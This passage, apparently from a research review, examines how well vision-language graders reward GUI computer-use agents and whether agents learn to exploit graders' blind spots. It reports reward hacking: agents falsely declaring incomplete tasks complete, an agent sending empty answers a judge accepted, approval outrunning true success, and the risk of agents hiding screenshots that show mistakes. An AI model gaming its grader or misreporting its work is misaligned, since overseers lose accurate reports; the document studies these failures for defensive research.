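A single missed error usually changes this reward only slightly. The grader may also catch more errors in ordinary training runs than on CUAStepBench, whose cases are deliberately difficult.

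The grades still have to contain some information. Researchers have found that even random rewards can improve some language models, but *GUI-G²* (2025) reports that random rewards made a model steadily worse at finding the right place to click.

### Do the step grades themselves help?

Wan and colleagues trained UI-TARS on Impress with simpler versions of SeekJudge's reward to see which parts mattered.

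| Reward | Success on training tasks | Test success |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, yes or no | 43.0% | 30.4% |
| SeekJudge, yes or no | 21.1% | 35.9% |
| SeekJudge, continuous score | 24.3% | 33.6% |
| SeekJudge, continuous score plus step grades | 30.1% | 38.8% |

Agents trained with a continuous score did slightly worse on the test tasks than those trained with SeekJudge's yes-or-no verdict, which was 5.5 points ahead of the rules. This was despite the continuous score's ability to rank eight failed runs that a yes-or-no reward would treat the same.

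Adding step grades raised test success by 5.2 points over the continuous score alone, but by only 2.9 points over the plain verdict. If test success varies by 2 points from run to run, two identical experiments would differ by more than 5.5 points about one time in twenty, so either gain could be luck. The evidence is stronger on the training tasks, where step grades raised success by 9 points over the plain verdict, about three times the typical difference between identical experiments.

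However, this is one agent on one group of tasks, in the setting where SeekJudge had its largest lead over the rules. The bottom row is the training run that produced that lead, so if that run went unusually well, the table exaggerates the value of step grades.

Wan and colleagues also trained agents with the variant described earlier, which credits each step separately. The table compares its test success with the default's.

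| Base agent | Chrome | Impress | Operating system | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | −1.7 | +1.5 | −10.0 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −4.9 | −4.6 | +10.3 | +0.3 |

The average change across all six settings is −1.6 points, so there is no sign of a benefit. The two large changes come from the operating-system tasks, where there are only 12 test tasks and ten points is little more than one task. Changes this large would be very unlikely if scores there varied by only 2 points between runs. Either the variant greatly helps one agent and harms the other, or the operating-system scores are noisier than Wan and colleagues estimate. If the scores are noisier, the standard error of 1.15 is also too low.

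### Training on step grades alone

*GUI-Shepherd* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) entirely replaces the rule-based reward with a grader that judges each action from the instruction and the screenshot taken before it. The only other reward is for writing actions in a valid format. This training raised UI-TARS-1.5-7B's success rate on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 phone tasks, from 32.8% to 40.5%. An agent trained with a rule-based reward at the end of each run reached 37.0%.

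Those percentages correspond to 38, 47 and 43 tasks, so training with step grades beat training with the rules by about four tasks. Half of the grader's training examples came from AndroidWorld, and the agent also trained there, so the result is weak evidence of how either would handle unfamiliar apps.

Chen and colleagues also compared their grader with a near-perfect reward, using recorded phone screens with known correct actions. The near-perfect reward raised the share of actions of the right type from 77.5% to 79.6% after 200 updates. The grader's reward raised it to 79.3% after 375 updates. This fits the theory that random grading errors mostly slow learning. But the near-perfect reward checked only the type of action and any typed text, not where the agent clicked, so the comparison is less informative about clicks on the wrong target.

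*PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also trained an agent on step grades alone, this time on live websites. The agent first browses and saves the screens it encounters. It then proposes several actions for each saved screen without executing them, and a grader accepts or rejects each one. The rule-based alternative to the grader rewards actions that match those from the agent's own successful runs.

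| Agent | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 27.5% | 18.1% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, matching rule | 34.7% | 27.8% | 29.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, step grades | 42.4% | 34.7% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 25.6% | 20.8% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, matching rule | 33.8% | 25.0% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, step grades | 43.2% | 30.6% | 28.2% |

Agents trained with step grades outperformed those trained with the matching rule in five of the six comparisons. Much of the advantage seems to come from more training data, because step grades also let agents learn from failed runs. The matching rule cannot use these runs because they provide no correct action to match. When He and colleagues trained the 4B agent only on screens from successful runs, the advantage of step grades on WebVoyager was about 2 points, compared with 7.7 points in the full experiment.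 Being able to use failed runs is a benefit of model grades, but it doesn't show that the grades are more accurate than the rule.

The test scores are also less certain than those from OSWorld or AndroidWorld. GPT-5 used the screenshots and record of each run to judge whether the agent had succeeded, so misreading a page could have raised or lowered any of the scores.

### Adding step grades to a rule-based reward

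Step grades can also supplement a rule-based reward. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* describes ADMIRE, a method in which GPT-4o extracts milestones from successful runs, such as "Search button clicked". The agent earns extra reward when the text description of its action is similar enough to the next milestone. The paper also compares ADMIRE with agents trained on GPT-4o's own step grades.

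| Agent and benchmark | Untrained | Rule-based reward | GPT-4o step grades | ADMIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, AndroidWorld | 18.1% | 26.7% | 27.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, AndroidWorld | 32.8% | 39.7% | 36.2% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, MobileMiniWob++ | 52.1% | 55.6% | 54.3% | 57.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MobileMiniWob++ | 57.6% | 51.1% | 58.8% | 61.1% |

ADMIRE did best in all four comparisons, while GPT-4o's step grades beat the rule-based reward in only two. But ADMIRE's results don't show how much misreading the screen hurts training, because its matching program compares two pieces of text and doesn't use screenshots. The program was right on 81.3% of 500 hand-labeled pairs, so ADMIRE's success suggests that rewarding progress within a run can help even when the reward is somewhat inaccurate.

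Shang and colleagues kept the rule-based reward and added, at half weight, an advantage computed from their subgoal-based step grades. They trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 75 OSWorld tasks in Chrome, Impress and the spreadsheet program Calc. The 65 held-out tasks were ones the untrained agent had not solved in 32 attempts. Scores are averages over three tests of each trained agent.

| Training | All 140 tasks | 75 training tasks | 65 held-out tasks |
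|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 42.1% | 0% |
| Rule-based reward only | 30.4% | 51.4% | 6.2% |
| Rules plus SeekJudge's step grades | 31.4% | 53.2% | 6.2% |
| Rules plus Shang and colleagues' step grades | 34.5% | 56.4% | 9.2% |

The step grades added 4.1 points over the rules alone, which meant solving about six held-out tasks instead of four. Scores for the same trained agent had a standard deviation of 5 to 6 points between tests, so the lead could easily be partly luck. Repeating the test also does not measure how much the result would change if the agent were trained again.

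SeekJudge's step grades added only 1 point here. On CUAStepBench, with both graders using the same underlying model, SeekJudge caught 31% of the wrong steps and Shang and colleagues' grader caught 57%. But 44% of the steps SeekJudge flagged were actually wrong, compared with only 31% for the other grader. Catching more mistakes may therefore be worth some extra false alarms, though a 3-point difference between the trained agents is weak evidence for this.

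### Does a more accurate grader train a better agent?

The most direct evidence comes from a further test by Shang and colleagues. They varied how their grader groups the steps of a run, which changed its accuracy, and trained an agent on Impress with each version.

| How the grader groups steps | Accuracy on *CUARewardBench* | Agent's success on Impress |
|---|---|---|
| No step grades, rule-based reward only | none | 41.6% |
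| Blocks of five screenshots | 73.4% | 38.1% |
| Whole run as one group | 75.4% | 41.6% |
| One group per subgoal | 81.2% | 43.3% |

Agents trained with more accurate graders did better, and the agent trained with the least accurate grader did worse than one trained without step grades. But the difference between the agents trained with the best and worst graders was only two or three of the 47 tasks, and the standard deviations between tests ranged from about 2 to 5 points.

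Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the quality of the labels used to train their grader. Graders that were 86.3%, 89.7% and 94.9% accurate raised AndroidWorld success from 32.8% to 33.6%, 34.4% and 36.2%, or by about one, two and four tasks. But the graders were choosing among proposed actions while the agent worked, so this test does not show what effect they would have had as training rewards.

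He and colleagues' 4B web agent scored almost the same on WebVoyager whether Qwen3-VL-4B (36.6%) or the stronger GPT-5-mini (36.8%) graded its steps during training. The smaller grader was more lenient, accepting over 70% of the actions, while GPT-5-mini accepted about half. They argue that leniency matters little because GRPO compares actions within a group, and that errors average out over many updates. At run time, by contrast, a single wrong preference can decide what the agent does.

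But averaging does not remove persistent misreadings. He and colleagues also do not report either grader's accuracy on these steps. GPT-5-mini may have been stricter without being much more accurate. If so, the similar results would be weak evidence about how much accuracy matters.

A link between more accurate step grades and better agents is plausible but not yet well established. Work outside graphical interfaces does not settle the question. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that language-model training tolerates faulty rewards, but it does not identify which errors affect the trained model.

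### Nobody has isolated misreading

Of these five studies, only the one by Shang and colleagues includes a count of the grader's visual errors, and that count comes from a benchmark, not from training. They sorted all 65 of their grader's wrong step grades on *CUARewardBench* by cause. Fifteen (23%) were visual or interaction misreadings, such as reading a later date as an earlier one or not noticing that a click had failed to register. The most common cause, at 42%, was lack of knowledge about the software. Unlike Lin and colleagues' breakdown of whole-run verdicts, this count applies directly to step grades.

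In one case, the agent had to open the latest email in a folder of bills. The list showed an email dated 3/1/2024 above one dated 12/1/2024. The agent clicked the 3/1/2024 email, and the grader compared the dates incorrectly and gave the click a perfect score. In training, this grade would encourage the agent to open the wrong email. But correcting all 15 misreadings would raise the grader's accuracy only from 81.2% to 85.5%, assuming nothing else changed. Even if accuracy matters a lot, misreading may account for a modest part of the loss with this grader.

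In the closest GUI experiment, *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) corrected training rewards for a visual grader's average error rates. Success rose from 12.9% to 14.4%, from 38.3% to 40.3% and from 38.5% to 39.9% in three desktop comparisons. The correction did not make the grader read screens more accurately, so the gains do not show how much misreading harms training. Sun and colleagues trained agents with two versions of their VeriCUA grader, but both versions could also inspect the live software.

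Some evidence from a video game suggests that false visual rewards are particularly harmful. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reports that in Montezuma's Revenge, mistakenly rewarding an agent slowed its learning more than giving it no reward for following instructions. No published study seems to have run the equivalent test on a GUI agent by changing only how well the grader reads the screen. The gains from step grades therefore don't show whether misreading harms these agents a lot or hardly at all.

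## Do agents learn to exploit what the grader cannot see?

Agents probably learn to exploit what at least some graders cannot see. In one experiment with GUI agents, the share of runs that a screenshot grader approved rose by 30 percentage points during training, while the share that passed rule-based checks rose by only 5. But the experiment does not show which of the grader's weaknesses the agent benefited from, and no published study seems to have found a GUI agent deliberately targeting such weaknesses.

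### Three explanations for the same wrong approval

Suppose a grader often misreads the small switch in the laptop example, and a trained agent keeps clicking the switch and getting approval. The agent may have clicked it just as often before training. Or training may have reinforced the mistake, so that an agent that first clicked the switch in 10% of its runs now clicks it in 40% because those clicks earned undeserved reward. This can happen even if the agent doesn't know that a grader exists. Or the agent may click the switch because it expects the grader to misread it.

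| Explanation | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| An existing error persists | the grader's error rate, measured before and after training, stays about the same |
| Training selects behavior that triggers errors | the false-success rate rises during training, and rises more than for an agent trained on a different reward |
| The agent deliberately aims at errors | its behavior depends on what it believes about the grader |

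Agents often claim success falsely, so a false claim alone does not show that an agent is deliberately targeting what the grader cannot see. *MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 256 tasks in a simulated phone. Depending on the agent, 16% to 40% of runs ended with the agent declaring an incomplete task complete.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) rates how far a response targets the evaluation, from 0 for a genuine attempt at the task to 10 for no genuine attempt, only manipulation of the evaluation. The scale is useful for describing behavior, but a score of 10 doesn't show that the agent is aiming at the evaluation, because a habit that training selected could score the same. Better evidence would come from telling the agent that a different grader, or none, will check its work, and seeing whether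 its behavior changes.

### Approval can rise much faster than success

Wan and colleagues graded every training run twice, once with the grader that supplied the reward and once with OSWorld's rule-based checks. The table shows how many percentage points each pass rate changed over 75 updates of Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged over the three task groups.

| Grader used as reward | Rise in approval | Rise in success by the rules | Rise the rules do not confirm | Approval minus success, start | Approval minus success, end |
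|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

The approval rate minus the success rate equals the share of runs that are false successes minus the share that are false failures. If the rules are right, at least 17.7% of all runs were therefore false successes by the end of training with CUAJudge. Part of the 25-point rise could be harmless, because CUAJudge may just have been rejecting fewer good runs.

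That is unlikely to explain all of it. About 40% of the agent's runs passed the rules at the start. Unless CUAJudge rejected more than 60% of those runs at first and almost none at the end, false successes must have increased. It rejected 22% to 46% of successful runs on the three test sets Wan and colleagues used. At those rates, false successes would have started at roughly 1% to 11% of all runs and risen to at least 18%.

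The rules also make mistakes, so some of the unconfirmed rise may come from good work that they rejected. In the check of about 1,000 runs described earlier, people agreed with the model's grade over the rules' in 48 of the 71 disputes, and those 48 were about 5% of all runs. If training made such cases more common, they could explain SeekJudge's 4 points but are unlikely to explain CUAJudge's 25.

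OS-Themis has the smallest unconfirmed rise, but this doesn't show that it is hard to exploit. It is a strict grader, and its false failures still outnumbered its false successes at the end of training. If both kinds of error increased, they would mostly cancel out in the net figure. Agents trained with OS-Themis, like those trained with CUAJudge, finished with lower test success than they had after 15 updates, so falling test success is not a reliable sign of reward hacking.

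The measurement shows almost nothing about whether agents exploit step grades. CUAJudge and OS-Themis supplied only verdicts on whole runs. SeekJudge's reward included step grades, but the table records only whether SeekJudge passed the run, so an agent could have collected undeserved step grades without affecting these figures. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists reward hacking among the weaknesses of process reward models, citing earlier work.

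The CUAJudge result looks like selection, since the grader and the tasks stayed the same while the gap widened. But the remaining failures may also become harder to recognize as an agent improves, whatever reward it trained on. CUAJudge did not grade the rule-trained agent's runs, so there is no comparison to separate these explanations. Wan and colleagues also did not sort the false successes by cause, which may include misread screens, the agent's persuasive account of its own work, or facts that no screenshot showed.

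### A trained agent that had never seen the grader

The audit in *MobileGym* is a small version of the missing comparison. The simulated phone stores its entire software state in a form a program can read, and Wu and colleagues used that state to compute the rewards for training Qwen3-VL-4B. They ran the agent on the same 59 tasks on a real phone before and after training. Another model, Qwen3.6-Plus, graded these runs, and people reviewed every verdict.

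| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True successes | 19 of 59 | 43 of 59 |
| Wrong verdicts | 5 of 59 (8.5%) | 7 of 59 (11.9%) |
| False successes | 4 | 4 |
| False failures | 1 | 3 |
| Failed runs that the grader accepted | 4 of 40 (10%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |

The difference between 8.5% and 11.9% is two runs. Chance alone would split the 12 errors at least this unevenly about three times in four. GPT-5.4 also made 12 errors on the same runs, 3 before training and 9 after. A split that uneven would happen by chance about one time in eight, so it is not strong evidence of a trend either.

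Wu and colleagues suggest that the trained agent's more complex runs contain more confident statements that could mislead the grader. This fits earlier evidence that graders rely heavily on the text record. But in both of the additional errors in the main audit, the grader rejected a good run, and a persuasive agent should make such rejections less common.

The agent never received a reward from Qwen3.6-Plus, so it had no opportunity to learn that grader's weaknesses. Yet the grader's false-success rate, the share of failed runs it accepted, rose from 10% to 25%. With only 56 failures, this could easily be chance, or training may have removed the obvious failures and left the subtle ones. On 15 other tasks that both versions of the agent nearly always failed, the grader judged all 30 runs correctly. A rising false-success rate therefore needs a comparison like this one before it counts as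 evidence of exploitation.

*MobileGym* also measures changes that a grader might not see. Its checking program compares the phone's full state before and after each run. The nine agents changed something unrelated to the task in 5% to 15% of runs. Sending an unintended message would be one such change, and a grader that sees only screenshots may miss it. The agent gains nothing from the change itself, but if the grader misses it, the agent is not penalized for a shortcut that caused it. *MobileGym*'s own reward cuts the score by 20% if the agent reaches the goal but also makes unexpected changes.

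### Clearer cases outside graphical interfaces

Robotics provides a more extreme example of a grader rewarding failed attempts. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to fit a nut onto a peg, using only a VLM's yes-or-no verdicts as the reward. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task in any of five runs. The VLM often marked the task as complete too early, sometimes as soon as the robot had picked up the object.

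This is good evidence for selection, because the simulator provided the true result. It also shows that selection does not require intention, since the robot's controller turns camera images into movements and does not reason in words about who is grading it. A GUI grader that accepts a filled-in form before the agent has submitted it would create a similar incentive. But a GUI agent starts out far more capable than this robot, so it would probably find real successes to learn from as well.

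*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated phone that agents operate by calling tools. The grader reads text instead of images. It checks every action that changes something against a reference solution and uses a language model to judge free text such as messages. During reinforcement learning on search tasks, an agent learned to send answers that contained no meaningful information but that the language model accepted. This form of reward hacking stopped after Froger and colleagues added a check on the style of the message. They do not report how often it had occurred.

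In the published example, the agent's written reasoning just before its empty answer describes an ordinary plan to count the events in the user's calendar. The example therefore does not show that the agent was trying to exploit the grader. Training may have selected the odd messages without the agent intending to exploit anything, or the written reasoning may leave out what produced them. Reading an agent's reasoning is thus not enough to rule out reward hacking.

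The revised grader agrees with people on 98% of 450 labeled runs. Those runs came from various models attempting the benchmark, so they don't test the grader on an agent trained over many updates to get higher scores.

### Measuring newly rewarded failures

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate failures that training rewarded from failures the models already had. They trained models to answer questions about images, mostly on a safety test where the model should answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged which answers were reward hacking, such as refusing a harmless question or inventing visual evidence.

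The newly rewarded failure rate is the share of hacking among answers that score higher than the model's answers did before reinforcement learning. In an invented example, the judge finds hacking in 300 of 1,000 answers, or 30%. The reward has gone up for 500 of the answers, and 200 of those are hacking. The newly rewarded failure rate is 40%, so hacking is more common among the answers that gained reward than among all answers.

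Yao and colleagues found this pattern in several of their settings and conclude that training actively creates failures. The measure doesn't quite show that, because the answer from before training may also have involved hacking, with only the score rising afterward. To count new failures, they would have to select the cases where the judge found no hacking in the earlier answer.

Training did make answers worse in another of the paper's experiments. When the reward checked only the form of the answer and favored refusals, the smallest model's answer quality fell by almost one point on a ten-point scale while its reward rose. On questions about charts, another format-only reward grew to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy grew to only 1.1 times its starting value.

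Adding visual evidence to the reward had opposite effects in two tests. On the safety questions, a program looked for keywords that seemed to describe the image, and hacking by the smallest model rose from 25.5% to 27.7%. On the chart questions, a VLM judged whether the evidence was really in the image, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that visual evidence helps only if the grader checks it reliably.

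This is plausible, since a keyword checker doesn't use the image and a model can satisfy it by mentioning the right objects. But the two tests differed in their questions as well as their checkers. On the charts, the same VLM graded the evidence during training and measured hacking afterward, so training could have reduced only the hacking that the VLM could detect. Both changes are also small. The increase with the keyword checker is more convincing because it appeared at all four model sizes.

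### Do larger models or better rewards prevent it?

The same experiments provide the best evidence that reward hacking is at least partly avoidable. The table shows the share of safety-test answers that the judge classified as hacking, excluding the deliberately ambiguous questions.

| Model size (parameters) | Reward for form only | Reward also checks the answer | Keyword check of visual evidence added |
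|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less with every reward, and checking the answer reduced hacking at all four sizes. With the reward that checked answers, average quality also improved or stayed about the same at every size. But the largest model still gave worse answers than before training in 26% of cases with that reward, and in 55% with the reward for form only.

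It is risky to infer from these models that larger GUI agents will be safer to train on weak grades. The models answered single questions, and the largest has 32 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading agents of December 2026. A more capable agent needs shortcuts less because it can do more tasks properly, but it may also find shortcuts that a weaker agent would miss.

The training method also matters. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues used a reward that strongly favored giving the same refusal to every question. The judge found hacking in 48% to 53% of answers after training with GRPO, compared with 67% to 68% with RLOO. They think that comparing scores within a group reduces the effect of an extreme reward. This is mildly encouraging for GUI agents, which developers often train with GRPO, though CUAJudge's approval rate diverged from the success rate with GRPO too.

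Gumbsch and colleagues had more success by making their grader stricter. A second VLM used three demonstrations of the task to rewrite the grader's instructions until the grader made as few false successes as possible. In a task where the robot had to move a can, the grader had originally accepted 26.1% of clips that ended before the task was complete and rejected no true successes. With the new instructions, it accepted none of the incomplete clips but rejected 31.2% of the true successes.

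Robots trained with the stricter grader performed better in simulation and on a real task. Overall accuracy would not have predicted this, and the measure *J* from the earlier theory fell slightly, from 0.74 to 0.69. This suggests that a false success the robot can easily reach does more harm than a larger number of missed successes. However, the error rates come from clips of the demonstrations, so they may differ during training.

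Another response is to keep retraining the grader on what the agent currently does. Hu and colleagues describe WebRL, a method for training web agents in which the grader learns from the agent's own runs as they change. If the agent drifts toward behavior missing from the grader's earlier training data, the new examples can cover it. Retraining helps less when the problem is hidden state or a detail that the grader cannot make out, because the new examples need correct labels, and labels based on the same screenshots may repeat the same mistake. Hu and colleagues regard keeping graders reliable under prolonged training as an open problem.

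In SmartSnap, another system that Hu and colleagues describe, the agent learns to collect screenshots that show its work is complete, so that a smaller grader has less to search through and is less likely to overlook the decisive screenshot. But this also lets the agent influence what the grader sees, and an agent rewarded for approval could learn to leave out the screenshot that shows a mistake.

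### How to find out

The most useful measurement would be the share of failed runs that the grader accepts at successive points in training. Researchers would have to identify the failed runs by checking the software's state, not by relying on the grader. They would also have to report separately the share of successful runs that the grader rejects, because a change in one error rate can hide a change in the other in a net gap like the one Wan and colleagues report.

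The same grader should also judge a second agent that was trained on the software's state instead of the grader's verdicts and has a similar success rate. If the false-success rate rises equally for both agents, the remaining failures have probably become harder to judge. If it rises more for the agent trained on the grader's verdicts, training has selected for behavior that the grader wrongly accepts.

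Detecting a rise in the false-success rate from 10% to 20% with reasonable reliability takes about 200 independent failed runs at each of two checkpoints. Wan and colleagues' training produced 64 runs per update, or 960 in every 15 updates, and each already has a verdict from both the grader and the rules. Researchers could therefore use the existing logs to measure how the rate changed, without training another agent. The estimate would be less precise than the totals suggest, because many of the runs repeat the same few tasks. The comparison with the rule-trained agent would require running CUAJudge on that agent's saved screenshots.

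To link a rise in false successes to misreading, people would have to sort the false successes from early and late in training by cause. If agents learn to exploit the grader's misreadings, false successes caused by errors such as misread switches and missed digits should make up a growing share of all failed runs.

Step grades are harder to test, because a check of the final state doesn't show which steps were good. A simulator like *MobileGym* can save the phone's state at any moment and start many copies from it, so researchers could run an agent several times from the state before a step and several times from the state after it. The difference in success rates estimates whether the step helped, which is the formal definition of a correct step. Repeating this at several training checkpoints would show whether the agent was learning to take useless or harmful steps that its grader approves.

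## Can the grader be made to read the screen better?

Graders become more accurate when they can re-examine a single screenshot to answer a specific question, and when they compare the screens before and after an action. It is less clear whether they read the screen better. Most tests counted correct grades or completed tasks, and both can improve without better reading if the grader knows what to look for or becomes stricter. The remedies in this section all use only screenshots and text, not the live software.

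### Asking about one screenshot at a time

SeekJudge turns a run into a text timeline and then generates questions about single screenshots. Wan and colleagues divide this work into four roles. *Condense* compares the screenshots before and after each action and describes what changed. *Ground* uses the earlier screenshot and the click's coordinates to name the element that was clicked. *Seek* reads the timeline and generates the questions, and *Analyze* answers them.

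In the laptop example, Seek might generate a question about whether the "Download automatically" switch is on after step 4. A correct answer would reveal the wrong click. But if the output from Condense already says that the click turned downloads off, Seek is unlikely to generate that question.

Wan and colleagues removed parts of the system and graded CUAStepBench again, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as Seek and Gemini 3.0 Flash as Analyze.

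| Changes described | Clicked elements named | Questions asked | F1 over wrong steps | F1 for whole runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 45.7% | 74.9% |
| yes | yes | no | 38.7% | 72.6% |
| yes | no | no | 40.1% | 72.3% |
| no | yes | no | 34.3% | 67.1% |

The questions added 7.0 points to the F1 over wrong steps, and describing the changes added 4.4. Naming the clicked element had no clear benefit, since it lowered the step score by 1.4 points and raised the run score by 0.3. Wan and colleagues did not test the questions without it, so it might still improve Seek's questions.

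The gain from asking questions is decent evidence that graders miss details on a first pass. Condense has to describe each change before anyone knows which detail will decide the grade, and a later question can recover what it left out. But the gain doesn't show that the model reads a given detail more accurately when asked about it. To test that, researchers would need to compare the answers with what the screenshots actually show.

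A weaker model gains less from the same arrangement. With Qwen3-VL-8B in all four roles, SeekJudge caught 20% of the wrong steps, compared with 13% for CUAJudge using the same model. But it also raised many more false alarms. Only 41% of the steps it flagged were wrong, compared with 67% for CUAJudge.

### Giving the grader rules and a magnifier

SeekJudge lets the model decide what to check. *GUI-PRA* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the grader written principles for this. GPT-5.1 wrote these general principles by comparing steps from 50 successful and 50 failed runs. One is that a form is ready to submit only once every required field is filled in. After duplicates were merged, 64 principles remained.

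When the agent proposes an action, the grader picks the five most relevant principles and turns them into checks for the current screen. It can then call visual tools up to four times before it scores the action. One tool lists the text and icons on the screen, another marks the position of an element the grader describes, and a third crops and enlarges a region. The agent proposes eight actions at each step and carries out the one with the highest score, so the grader guides the agent while it works and does not train it.

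Xiong and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B as both agent and grader on AndroidWorld, the set of 116 phone tasks.

| Grader | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 47.6% |
| Plain step grader | 49.6% |
| GUI-PRA without the visual tools | 50.0% |
| GUI-PRA without the principles | 51.7% |
| Full GUI-PRA | 54.7% |

The visual tools added 4.7 points, or five to six tasks. Extra computation alone does not explain the gain, because a plain grader that scored every action three times and averaged the results reached only 48.3%.

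However, the grader barely improved when Xiong and colleagues tested its judgment directly. On the 438 phone cases in OS-Critic Bench, where the grader classifies a proposed action as right or wrong, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 64.3%, a gain of about five cases, and F1 fell from 69.1% to 67.9%. One possible explanation for the gain on AndroidWorld is that an agent choosing among eight actions only needs the best one to score highest, even if the grader would misjudge some of them on their own. The gain could also be partly luck.

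The quality of the principles matters too. When the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote them, accuracy on the same cases fell to 61.6%, below that of the plain grader. Many of its principles were shallow, such as checking that a tap falls inside a visible button, which many wrong taps also do.

The tools address only some of the errors. Xiong and colleagues examined 50 AndroidWorld runs to find out why the plain grader's scores were unreliable. They found missing knowledge about how to judge the step in 46% of the runs and visual ambiguity in 34%, with some runs showing both. The visual share is close to the 30% that Lin and colleagues found for whole-run verdicts, though it also includes cases where the grader never looked for the evidence.

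The tools can also misread the screen. In one run, the pointing tool repeatedly mistook the Google Lens shortcut for the Camera app, and the agent went back and forth between Lens and the home screen until it failed. The grader can try another tool if one reports that it found nothing, but it gets no such warning when a tool gives a confident wrong answer. The enlarging tool uses Qwen3-VL-8B to interpret the crop, so it provides a closer view without a better model to read it.

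### Comparing the screens before and after

GUI-PRA judges an action before it happens. Once the agent has acted, a grader can also use the new screenshot. *VisCritic* (Qian, 2026) compares the screens from before and after the action without first describing them in words.

An image encoder divides each screenshot into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. For each patch *i*, the system subtracts the vector before the action from the vector after it:

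Δᵢ = *F*ᵢ(after) − *F*ᵢ(before).

The length of this difference, *M*ᵢ = ‖Δᵢ‖, measures how much the patch changed. The patches then get weights

αᵢ = exp(*M*ᵢ/β) / Σⱼ exp(*M*ⱼ/β),

where β is a learned constant, so the patches that changed most count most. A final network combines the changes with the action and the user's instruction. It outputs the probability that the action worked, a progress score from −1 to 1, and a type of error, such as "wrong target" or "no effect". Comparing vectors should be more robust than comparing pixels, since a slight shift in layout can alter thousands of pixels without changing what the screen means.

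Qian tested whether this helps by building two comparison graders with the same final network. One received text descriptions of the expected changes and the other raw pixel differences. The table shows their F1 scores on phone and web steps for judging whether an action had worked.

| Evidence | Changes in appearance only | Changes in content | No effect | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text descriptions | 58.3% | 74.1% | 62.7% | 66.2% |
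| Pixel differences | 71.6% | 63.8% | 78.4% | 70.5% |
| VisCritic | 84.3% | 85.6% | 84.2% | 84.6% |

Of the designs discussed here, VisCritic has the most direct test of perception. The text-based grader did worst on changes that are easy to see but awkward to describe, such as a highlighted button or a switched icon. A version of VisCritic with a much smaller image encoder still scored 80.3% on AndroidWorld, above the text-based graders tested there, so the encoder's size does not explain VisCritic's lead.

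But the test checks whether an action had its intended effect, which is easier than checking whether it helped. In the laptop example, the click turns the switch on, as intended. VisCritic would have to catch the mistake through its progress score, and Qian trained that score with a crude rule. In a successful run of 20 steps, step 5 counts as a quarter of the way to the goal and step 10 as half, whatever the agent did there.

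The other training labels are also rough. Qian generated about 202,000 examples from existing runs without new human labels. Every step of a successful run counts as correct, even a pointless one. Many of the examples labeled wrong pair an action with a screenshot from a different run, or pair two screenshots with an action that did not lead from one to the other. These mismatches are probably easier to spot than an agent's plausible mistakes, so the 84.6% would be less impressive if the test cases were made the same way.

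VisCritic also raised task success when the agent could retry steps that the grader rejected. An agent built on Qwen2.5-VL went from 22.8% to 29.4% on WebArena, a set of 812 web tasks, compared with 26.5% for the best text-based grader. On OSWorld it went from 14.2% to 17.1%, slightly behind the best text-based grader's 17.4%. Qian suggests that text may work better on desktops because so much of the screen is text.

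VisCritic's main weakness is small text. Qian notes that it can easily miss a counter changing from 3 to 4. It can help a grader notice that a dialog opened or that a click did nothing, but it is less useful for the digits, dates and minus signs that caused several of the misreadings described earlier. It adds only 66 milliseconds per step, compared with 6.7 seconds for GUI-PRA's investigation. That speed would suit training, but Qian used VisCritic only to check agents at work.

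### Following an item through the run

A before-and-after comparison covers only one step. If the agent selects a file in step 3 and deletes it in step 12, the evidence is spread across the run. *StainFlow* describes a grader that tracks such items, or entities, from screen to screen. It first finds steps where the state of a relevant entity changes and treats them as candidates for real progress. It then checks each candidate against the screenshots that show the entity. In the laptop example, the entity would be the "Download automatically" switch, and the evidence would include the screens before and after the click.

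The grader can use a different number of screenshots for each entity instead of a fixed number of neighboring screens. This should help it find evidence, but a model still has to recognize the entity and read its state correctly. If a switch changes between two screenshots but the model reads it as off in both, the tracker will find no change to investigate.

The design improved reinforcement learning on AndroidWorld, where its rewards supplemented a rule-based reward, and improved judgments of whether runs on OGRBench were complete. Neither test measured how accurately the grader read the entities, so the gains could come entirely from better selection of screenshots. The experiments were fairly small, and *StainFlow* leaves longer training and larger datasets to future work.

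### Should the grader see what happened next?

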